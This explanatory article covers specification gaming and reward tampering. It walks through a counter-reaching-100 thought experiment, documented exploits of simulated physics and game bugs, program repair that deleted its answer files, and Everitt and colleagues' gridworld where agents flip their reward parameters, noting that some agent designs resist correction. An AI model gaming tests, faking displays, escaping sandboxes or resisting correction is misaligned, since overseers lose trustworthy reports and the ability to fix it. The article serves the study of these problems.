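# Goals defined over environment rules that an AI agent can change

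## How a goal can depend on rules the agent can change

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in order to reach a goal. The people who set the goal rarely describe the result they want in full, and usually state it in terms of a system that already has rules, such as a game's score, a software test or the physics of a simulated world. The goal's meaning then depends on those rules. "Win the game" describes the intended outcome only while the game counts wins the way its designers expected. If the agent can exploit, rewrite or bypass the rules, it can meet the goal as stated without producing the intended result.

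Cases of this kind long circulated among researchers as anecdotes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 examples of a broader category, in which an agent satisfies an objective as written but misses its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. The agents range from simulated creatures that exploited faulty physics to recent language models.

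### The agent and its surroundings

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, based on the results. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward from the state of the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The chapter always places the computation of reward there, because it defines the agent's task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a convention for setting up problems. In practice, a reward function is code on a computer, and an agent that can edit files may be able to change it.

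A simulator is a program that computes what happens in an artificial world, including its physics. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. A grader is the program or person that decides whether a task counts as done. Language models also have a harness, the code around the model that runs it, gives it tools, and records and selects its results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits this into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and adds up the grades. Here, "environment rules" means whatever in any of these parts determines how the system responds to the agent and scores the result.

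### Four ways to reach 100

Suppose a company gives a program the instruction "make the counter reach 100". The counter is part of a job-processing system, where a line of code adds one to it for each finished job. A manager grades the task by looking at a display on another machine that shows the count, and she treats the task as done when the display reads 100. She wants a hundred finished jobs, but the instruction doesn't mention jobs because, under the rules as she understands them, the counter reaches 100 only when a hundred jobs are finished.

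The agent can finish a hundred jobs, in which case 100 means what the manager takes it to mean.

The agent can also submit malformed jobs. If the line of code checks only that a file has come back, and not what the file contains, a hundred empty files will bring the counter to 100. This is a flaw exploit, in which the agent gains from an error in a rule without changing the rule. The counter still shows correctly that a hundred files came back, and anyone who knows about the error can open them and count the real jobs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the reward that the running code implements. In the case of the empty files, the two differed before the agent did anything.

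If the agent can edit the code, it can change the rule by rewriting the line that adds to the counter so that each job adds 100. One job is then enough to reach 100, or none if the new line sets the counter to 100 directly. The instruction's wording is the same, but it now describes a different outcome, and no one can tell from the counter how many jobs were done without finding out what the line did and when it changed. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this kind of behavior to an employee hacking into the payroll system and adding a zero to their monthly salary.

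The agent can also leave the jobs, the line and the counter alone and replace the display with a picture of the number 100. This is a boundary crossing, because the agent acts outside the system in which the rules were supposed to hold. The counter may still be at 3, and an inspector who read all the counting code would find nothing wrong with it, but the manager can't learn anything about the counter or the jobs from her screen. Anthropic guards against a milder form of this confusion by grading the outcome separately from the transcript. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

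An agent whose instruction refers to a counter may pursue the counter's display instead. A thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives one reason. A box shows a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and an agent reads the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent cannot tell from experience which one the reward follows. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward follows the camera, so the agent then works to raise the camera's reading. The argument assumes an agent advanced enough to think of the experiment and willing to try it when the risk is small, but it shows that a long record of agreement between a counter and its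 display is no evidence that the agent has learned to aim at the counter.

### Rules at the start and rules at the end

The goal "make the counter reach 100" is ambiguous when an agent can edit the line of code that updates the counter. It could mean causing events that the original line would have counted to 100, or causing whatever the line in force at the end counts as 100. The two readings agree as long as nobody can edit the line, which is probably why people who write such instructions seldom notice the ambiguity.

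They diverge when the agent edits the line. For example, an agent might have time for 40 jobs, and rewriting the line so that each job adds 100 might take as long as one job.

| | Jobs finished | Count by the rules at the start | Count by the rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the line alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rewrites the line first | 39 | 39 | 3,900 |

The edit loses the agent a job under the starting rules but gains it 3,860 points under the final rules, and the agent cannot reach 100 without some such trick. Even without a special motive to deceive, the agent will make the edit if it maximises the count, the count uses the later rule, and the agent has found out that it can edit the line.

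Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved general results of this kind for agents that can rewrite their own utility function, a rule that scores each step of the agent's history between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the total of these scores, with each later step multiplied by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. What the paper calls a hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function that will be in force by then. Such an agent gets the highest possible total by switching to a function that returns 1 whatever happens in the world, so no other course of action can beat the switch. The paper warns that an agent built to maximise the reward it receives at each step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning,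 has this incentive.

In the same paper, a realistic agent evaluates the future by its current utility function and foresees that its later self will act on whatever function it then has. The paper gives the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a way to set its own utility to 1 permanently. A realistic agent declines because its later self would have no reason to win at chess, and lost games score poorly under its current function. An agent that uses its current function but ignores how a rewrite would change its later behaviour is indifferent to rewriting, and may damage itself by accident.

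A realistic agent, which judges outcomes by the rules at the start, will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply to an agent that alters the chess program to give reward for lost games. The counter example has the same gap. If the rule at the start was "whatever the display shows", the agent can satisfy it completely by making the display false, without changing the rule.

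### Why a sandbox boundary is a rule of the test

NIST's *Sandbox*, an entry in the US standards institute's security glossary, describes a restricted, controlled environment in which a program can use only the resources it is authorised to use, usually without access to the file system or the network. A sandbox in this sense is similar to a list of permissions. Each permission determines how the system responds when the program tries to do something, just as the counting line determines how the system responds to a finished job.

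The sandbox boundary also affects what a score means. Suppose the hundred jobs are a test of what the agent can do unaided, and the agent gets out of the sandbox and copies a hundred finished jobs from another machine. The jobs are real, the counting line is intact, and the display is accurate. But the manager has learned nothing about whether the agent can do the work, which was the purpose of the test. The task required the agent to use only what was in the sandbox, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

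Krakovna and colleagues observed that people who specify tasks commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. They say this is true for an agent in a sandboxed simulator but false for one acting in the real world, where every specification has some physical form that the agent might reach. The sandbox protects the scoring code only while the agent stays inside, and an agent may leave without breaking anything. Dharna and colleagues recount early experiments in which agents learning to command army units in the game StarCraft II ran out of the zone where the simulator gave them control. The game's built-in program then took over the units and fought competently, and the reward went up.

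### When changing the rules is the task

Changing the rules is not wrong in itself, and a task can require it. *Code over Words* (2026) describes the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the rules are blocks of words that the player can push around the game world. Breaking up the line WALL IS STOP lets the player walk through walls, and forming ROCK IS YOU lets the player control a rock. In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) built a test for language models on a simplified version of the game and told the models that they could change the rules by moving blocks. To win in one layout, a model must break the rule that walls stop movement, make the rule that reaching the door wins, and go to the door.

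Even that game has rules the player must take as given. In the version that Cloos and colleagues built, a rule takes effect only when its three blocks line up horizontally. A model that altered the game's program to mark the level as won would also have changed a rule, but nobody would count that as a solution.

The two cases differ in what the person who set the goal assumed. In Everitt and colleagues' formal model of reward tampering, the user assumes, explicitly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and the agent tampers with the reward function when it influences that function by making some of those conditions fail. This means nobody can identify tampering from a log of the agent's actions alone. If the manager had asked for a repair because the counter was counting jobs twice, editing the line would have been the assigned task. Judging an agent's use of a loophole takes the same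 care. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written but found a better solution for the user through a loophole in the airline's policy.

### Measures that fail with every rule intact

A goal can also go wrong when all the rules stay in place and work as designed. Suppose the agent picks the hundred shortest jobs in the queue and finishes every one properly. The line counts them correctly, and the display accurately shows 100 finished jobs. The manager is still unhappy because she chose a poor measure, which ignored that her customers were waiting for the long jobs.

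In many of the best-known stories about misbehaving agents, the environment worked as designed, but the designers of the training rewarded the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues retell the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the score circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the course. In the dungeon game NetHack, agents trained on points stayed near the top of the dungeon killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet that a player is supposed to retrieve.

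The manager can deal with the short jobs by weighting each job by its length or its value to customers, but a better measure doesn't help against an agent that can rewrite the counting line, because the agent can rewrite that measure just as easily.

The literature does not name these things consistently, and "reward hacking" often covers all of them. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, divide it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward function, and reward tampering, where it changes the function. The 2021 paper extends tampering to the information that the function receives, which would include the false display. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how people test language models, warns against pooling the different mechanisms into a single rate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases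 by the part of the system the agent exploits, and its environment level includes both rewriting tests and camera-angle tricks. Of these, only rewriting a test changes a rule. A robot hand that hovers in front of the camera to look as if it is holding an object exploits what the grader cannot see.

Some cases are hard to classify. Dharna and colleagues list the StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds under weaknesses of the environment, because the researchers fixed the problem by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behaviour would have belonged under flaws in the reward if the researchers had instead deducted reward whenever the built-in program took over.

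## Evolved creatures and game players that exploited simulated physics

The empty files in the counter example exploited a flaw without changing any rule. The best-documented real cases of this kind come from simulated physics, many of them from digital evolution, in which a program makes slightly altered copies of a set of designs, scores each one with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from this field, chosen from about 90 submissions. The anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how common such exploits are. But the contributors had run the experiments themselves, and they usually recorded which rule failed and how they responded.

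Evolved creatures that happened to gain from an error in the simulated physics scored well and left more descendants, so the behaviour spread. The creatures had no desires, so they weren't trying to cheat.

### Swimming by twitching

Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures had bodies made of connected blocks, and a small neural network in each creature applied forces at its joints. Sims evolved the bodies and the networks together for walking, jumping and swimming. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

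The failure was in the rule that moved the creatures forward in time. A simulator cannot follow motion continuously, so it recalculates the position and speed of everything after each short time step, treating speeds and forces as constant during the step. Sims first used the simplest version of this procedure, the explicit Euler method. It was accurate enough for ordinary movements, but errors built up in fast ones.

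A weight on a frictionless spring is enough to explain where the extra energy comes from. Call its displacement x, its velocity v, and the rate at which it swings ω, in radians per second. At ω = 1 a full swing takes about 6.3 seconds, and at ω = 10 about 0.63 seconds. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, and the energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², which stays constant on a real frictionless spring. One Euler step of length h gives:

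new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

When these new values go into the energy formula, the terms containing x times v cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωh)². That factor is greater than 1 wherever the weight is, so every step adds energy.

If ω = 10, h = 0.01 seconds and the weight is released from rest at x = 1, v² + ω²x² starts at 100. The weight does not move during the first step, because its speed at the start was zero. The spring still pulls on it for the full hundredth of a second and gives it a speed of 1, which raises the total to 101. On a real spring, the weight would have moved in a little as it sped up, and the spring would have lost exactly the energy the weight gained.

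| Rate of swing ω | Energy after 1 second, h = 0.01 s | Energy after 1 second, h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times the start | 1.001 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 1.11 times |
| 30 | about 5,500 times | 2.5 times |

At ω = 1, a second of motion adds about 1% to the energy, too little to notice in an animation. At ω = 10, the energy nearly triples. For a small step length h, the growth over a time t is close to e raised to the power ω²ht. Swinging ten times as fast therefore multiplies the exponent by 100, while a step ten times shorter only divides it by ten and takes ten times the computing. These figures are for a frictionless spring, whereas the simulated water slowed Sims's creatures down. But a fast enough twitch, unlike a slow stroke, could gain more energy from the error than it lost to the water. The parts that twitched were probably small, because small parts are easier to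 move back and forth quickly.

Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method, which estimated the error at each step and adjusted the step length accordingly. He also had to correct how it handled collisions, because creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way flew into the air. After these fixes, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

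Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the time steps became long enough for a robot's lowest cells to sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

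This case is close to the border between exploiting a flaw and changing a rule. The robots' bodies altered the time step, which is part of the physics, but not the formula that set it. Treating the formula as the rule fits the repair better, because the researchers adjusted the formula, set a larger minimum body size, and increased the damping where a robot touched the ground.

### An aircraft that stopped without any force

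In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) tried to evolve programs that stop a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. The aircraft must stop within 335 metres, the force on the cable must stay below 360 kilonewtons, and the pilot must not feel more than 2.8 times the force of gravity. An aircraft arriving at 100 metres per second, the top speed in the specification, must decelerate at an average of about 1.5 times gravity to stop in that distance, so the program has some margin, but not much. The system ran each program in a simulator and added up penalties for missing the requirements, so a perfect program would score zero.

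Feldt expected evolution to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, who date the episode to 1997, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs also solved the problem in very different ways, which added to the suspicion that something was wrong. A search found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so attention turned to the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its last 9. The simulator then recorded no strain on the hook, the cable or the pilot. Harder braking worsened the score, as Feldt intended, only until the force overflowed, after which the most destructive landing got the best score.

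Lehman and colleagues do not say how Feldt corrected the calculation. The 80 programs in his 1998 paper appear to come from a working simulator, because even the best failed 392 of 10,000 test landings and the average was about 1,300 failures.

Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, hoping they would fail on different landings so that a majority vote would hide the failures. But one simulator graded all of them, and he warned that this made it "a single point of failure". An error in the simulator can push every program towards the same bad solution, and a vote then gives no protection.

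### A million points in Q*bert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. The next case involves one of these games, which the researchers had not written and did not plan to fix. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play one game, and combined the 50 best into the next network. The stated goal was the game's own score.

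In Q*bert, where the player jumps between platforms, one trained agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game should have advanced to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the agent collected points until the time limit, finishing with close to a million. The previous record for such programs was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues, and the game's own counter resets after 99,999. The team described the bug after watching the agent play but could not explain why it happened. The game's original developers had not known about it, although they had worked on a different version.

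The trick was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network through 30 games with slightly different openings, and 22 ended with a low score. The average score, about 263,000, was typical of neither the successful games nor the others. They don't report fixing the game. They were comparing algorithms on a standard set of games, and correcting Q*bert would have made their scores harder to compare with other people's.

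The same algorithm also found a way to score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the platforms, but two accounts disagree about the rules. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points to get a new one. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. The agent behaves the same way in both accounts, but it exploits a flaw only if the second is right. Under the first, the game works as designed and its score is a poor measure of progress.

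### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

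The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage.

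This "box surfing" was possible because the simulator's movement rule let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground. If the agent was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too. A real person standing on a crate cannot drag it across a floor this way, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull.

The researchers counted box surfing among six stages of strategy that they presented as the main result, but they also listed it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents had exploited. Bowen Baker said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that the team had not expected it but found it exciting. They did not change the movement rule, and by 458 million games the hiders had learned to counter box surfing by locking the boxes before building the shelter. This was only partly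 successful, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

Another exploit did lead to a repair. Packt Hub's report on the team's list of surprising behaviours describes hiders that occasionally ran away from the play area with a box and kept going. The researchers added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. This changed the reward but not the physics, which was one of the two repairs open to the StarCraft researchers when their units ran out of bounds. The list also includes hiders that used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. OpenAI wrote that agents "quite often" find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

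More recent agents need much less practice to find strategies in such a world. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent that could reason about what had happened and revise its play. The agent saw the scene only through generated first-person images. Its strategies resembled those from the main stages of the 2019 study, and it reached them quickly because it was pretrained. Such an agent may also find exploits of the physics sooner, though the comparison did not test that.

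### How people noticed

*EC surprising us again*, a March 2026 post by a researcher at Tsukuba, describes a student's attempt to evolve soft virtual robots. The student sent him a graph of the best fitness in each generation, which started low, rose, and levelled off, as it should in a successful run. The researcher knew the problem was tricky, so he asked for a video. It showed a robot that had used a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

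The score did not reveal the problem here, and in the other cases it helped only by being suspiciously good. Feldt's results came too soon, and the Q*bert trick became clear when people watched the game. A flying robot is easy to notice, but a creature that gains 1% in energy each second from integration errors would look like a slightly better swimmer, so published stories probably overrepresent spectacular exploits.

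### Simulators learned from data

People wrote all the simulators described so far, but a simulator can also be a neural network trained on recordings of an environment to predict what happens next. Researchers call this a world model, and an agent can practise in it without using the original environment. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one in *World Models* (2018) for a scene from the shooting game Doom, in which the agent must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The network learned to generate the monsters, fireballs and walls, and the agent trained only on the network's output.

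The network assigns probabilities to many possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the less likely ones occur. Ha and Schmidhuber reported in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) that at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves almost no randomness, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did. An agent trained there usually reached the perfect score of 2,100 time steps, but in the real game it did worse than an agent that acted at random.

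To fix this, they raised the temperature, which made the learned game harder than the real one, and the agent sometimes died through bad luck. One agent trained this way lasted about 900 time steps in the learned game. Agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game too, probably because an exploit works only if the simulator responds to it the same way each time. The added randomness makes the model's errors harder to rely on, but doesn't remove them. The researchers also discussed models that estimate their own uncertainty, and judged that these help but don't fully solve the problem.

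A learned simulator is harder to fix than a hand-coded one. Feldt could look for the calculation that overflowed, but no single line of code stopped the monsters from firing. That error was spread across the network's weights, so correcting it requires more training or better data.

*RENEW* (2026), which tries to repair learned models using preference judgements, calls exploitation the central vulnerability of training an agent in a learned model. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) lists it among the field's persistent challenges and says a common precaution is to let the agent look only a few steps ahead in the model. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils everything after it, a ten-step prediction is sound about 90% of the time and a hundred-step prediction about 37%.

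Some evidence suggests that the precaution works. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. On the Acrobot Swingup task, its predicted and actual returns were close in 30 test episodes, so it may not have been exploiting the model. According to the paper, this is probably because of the short horizon. The result comes from a single task, and the model may be less accurate on others, according to the paper.

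*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether exploitation can be ruled out in principle. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The paper calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

value of π in the model > value of π′ in the model, but

value of π′ in reality > value of π in reality.

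A robot's model might rank a shortcut across ice above a detour when the real robot would fall on the ice. The paper proves that if an agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, every model that ranks policies differently from reality contains such a reversed pair, unless all policies tie in the model or in reality. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't generally help. For reward functions, a finite list guarantees, under mild conditions, that some imperfect substitute is safe, but the paper gives a counterexample to the matching claim for world models.

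The proof shows that a reversed pair exists, but training might never reach it, and the loss might be tiny if it did. The paper relaxes the definition by a tolerance ε, which makes it possible to calculate a horizon within which planning is safe. This agrees with the practical advice to keep predictions short.

According to the paper, any exploit of a faulty model can also be restated as an exploit of a faulty reward function in the true environment, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose, for example, that the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and every policy being compared chooses its buttons without regard to the situation. An error about what the buttons do then cannot change the ranking of the policies, but a reward function that rewards the wrong button can.

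### Numerical checkers

An algorithm can also exploit a physics model that calculates a score without simulating motion. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the algorithm found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it.

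Checkers for pure mathematics have the same weakness. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for mathematical constructions, and they reported loopholes in the numerical code that scored the results. For example, suppose a construction requires a function that is never negative, and the checker tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid can catch this function, but one that oscillates faster can still pass. Requiring a proof that the function is never negative, verified step by step by a proof checker, would rule out all such functions.

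### What a patch leaves open

In these cases the agents did not change the rules. The creatures' twitching did not alter Sims's integration method, and Q*bert awarded the million points using its original code. Researchers could therefore inspect the rule afterwards, correct it and run the experiment again. Lehman and colleagues include one exception, in which a system called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored them by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. Without the answers to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others, although the programs were still broken. This was reward tampering by the definition in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, because the candidate interfered with information that the score depended on, even though it did so without planning.

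Even when an algorithm doesn't change the rules, correcting one flaw in them does not show that no others remain. The physicists working with Punch changed their energy model so that atoms could no longer share a point. When the algorithm ran again, it found more solutions with excellent energies, but these violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent, but replication still sped up. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then switched the test to the varied inputs of the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed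 the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed. On his third attempt, Ofria succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Each patch removes the highest-scoring exploit, and the next search then favours the best one that remains. If researchers see nothing suspicious in a later run, they have evidence only about flaws that the search could reach and that they could recognise. A longer search or a more capable agent may find others.

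## A gridworld where the agent can rewrite its reward

Apart from the program that deleted its answer files, the agents in simulated physics gained from rules they left unchanged. In their paper on reward tampering (2019, revised 2021), Everitt and colleagues studied what happens when an agent can change the rules. They designed a small artificial world where part of the reward function is laid out as floor tiles that the agent can step on. They took the idea from the movable rule blocks in the game Baba Is You, according to their post about the work.

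The world is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | agent | wall | goal | goal |
| 2 | | user | | | |
| 3 | | | diamond | rock | |
| 4 | Θ_rock | | | | rock |
| 5 | Θ_diamond | | | | |

The agent pushes a rock or the diamond by walking into it. It can walk over the user and over the two squares marked Θ, but it can neither cross nor move the wall. The user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At each time step t, the agent receives this reward:

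R_t = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in goal area)

Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and it flips when the agent stands on its square. The values start out reversed, with Θ_rock at +1 and Θ_diamond at −1, so the agent earns a point per step for each rock in the goal area and loses a point per step for the diamond. When the agent visits the user, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

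The agent starts beside the wall with the user directly below it. It can leave through the user's square or go left and around, which takes two more moves. The user relies on the agent not to walk around and not to step on the parameter squares. An agent that does neither meets the user on its first move, and from then on only the diamond earns points. But the agent can make rocks and diamonds both worth +1, either by avoiding the user and flipping Θ_diamond or by visiting the user and then flipping Θ_rock.

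The parameter squares stand for whatever lets an agent reach its reward code in a real system. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game. An agent that found the bug could in principle set its own score. They also cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

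### The reward function as a variable

Standard models of reinforcement learning have one fixed reward function. Everitt and colleagues use two sets of parameters. The intended parameters, Θ*, describe what the user wants and never change. The implemented parameters, Θ_t, are the ones in the running code at time t. If S_t is the state of the board, then

reward the agent observes = R(S_t; Θ_t)

reward the user intends = R(S_t; Θ*)

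A probability rule, P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t), describes how the implemented parameters change from one step to the next. It includes the agent's action A_t because the agent can flip a parameter, and Θ* because the user's corrections depend on what the user wants. Nothing on this board is random, so a parameter always flips when the agent stands on its square, both reset when the agent is at the user, and otherwise they stay the same.

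The model also requires the user's conditions, represented as a set of permitted combinations of state and action. An agent tampers when it influences the implemented parameters by breaking one of these conditions.

To work out when an agent has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Here, two such chains lead from the agent's first action to its next reward:

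A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The chain through S₂ represents the agent moving objects into the goal area, which is how the user wants it to earn reward. The chain through Θ₂ represents the agent changing what the objects are worth. A chain shows that the agent may have a reason to use it, but doesn't prove that it does. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. Without a chain, the agent cannot have such a reason, however capable it is. Everitt and colleagues therefore looked for agent designs that remove the chain through Θ₂.

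Engineers could instead isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

### Judging the future by the current reward

The main design, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), leaves the parameters as easy to reach as before. It changes how the agent compares its plans. At time k, a standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

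Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

and a current-reward agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where both sums run over all later steps t. Like the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' 2016 paper, the standard agent uses the parameters that will be in force at each later step, while the current-reward agent uses those in force now.

Suppose an agent at time 1 considers flipping Θ_diamond and then putting the diamond and one rock in the goal area. A standard agent expects 1 + 1 = 2 points per step. A current-reward agent still values the diamond at −1, so it expects −1 + 1 = 0. The flip gains this agent nothing, because it scores the plan by Θ₁, which was set before it acted.

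To plan this way, the agent has to predict the states a plan would lead to and evaluate each one with the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this query access. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require it, since the agent needs only the reward it receives at each step.

Removing the direct chain through Θ₂ leaves a longer one:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent makes a new plan at every step using its current parameters, so changing Θ₂ changes what it does next. An agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after a correction, try to remove them. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent. They describe two kinds of current-reward agent, which differ in whether they take this inconsistency into account.

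A TI-considering (time-inconsistency-considering) agent predicts that its later self will follow its later reward function. It plans backwards, working out what it would do at the last step for every possible state and setting of the parameters, then at the step before that, and so on back to the present. On this board, it predicts that if it meets the user, its later self will put the diamond in the goal area, which gives −1 per step under its present reward function. If it walks around the user, its later self will put both rocks there, which gives 2 per step. The extra reward outweighs the two extra moves, so the agent avoids the user and collects rocks. It also stays off the parameter squares. The realistic agent in the 2016 paper is of this type.

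A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present self will choose every later move, so it expects to collect the same things whether or not it meets the user. It takes the direct route because that reaches the rocks two moves sooner. The route passes through the user's square, where the parameters change. When the agent next plans, it uses the corrected reward function and goes for the diamond.

The table shows what each agent ends up with if each goal square holds one object.

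| Agent | Final Θ_diamond, Θ_rock | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | diamond and one rock | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | +1, −1 | diamond | 1 | 1 |

Only the agent with the lowest observed reward does what the user wanted. According to Everitt and colleagues, the standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds. If the goal area had room for only two objects, the agent could also observe a reward of 2 per step without flipping a parameter, by avoiding the user and collecting both rocks. Flipping a parameter raises the final reward rate only if all three objects fit in the goal area. The standard agent would then observe a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward would be −1.

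The TI-ignoring agent reached the user only because the user happened to be on the shortest route from its starting position. It isn't designed to look for the user, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have collected the rocks. It also has no reason to avoid a parameter square in its way, so it may change its own reward by accident. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

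Everitt and colleagues suggest that variants of SARSA, which learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, may naturally be TI-ignoring.

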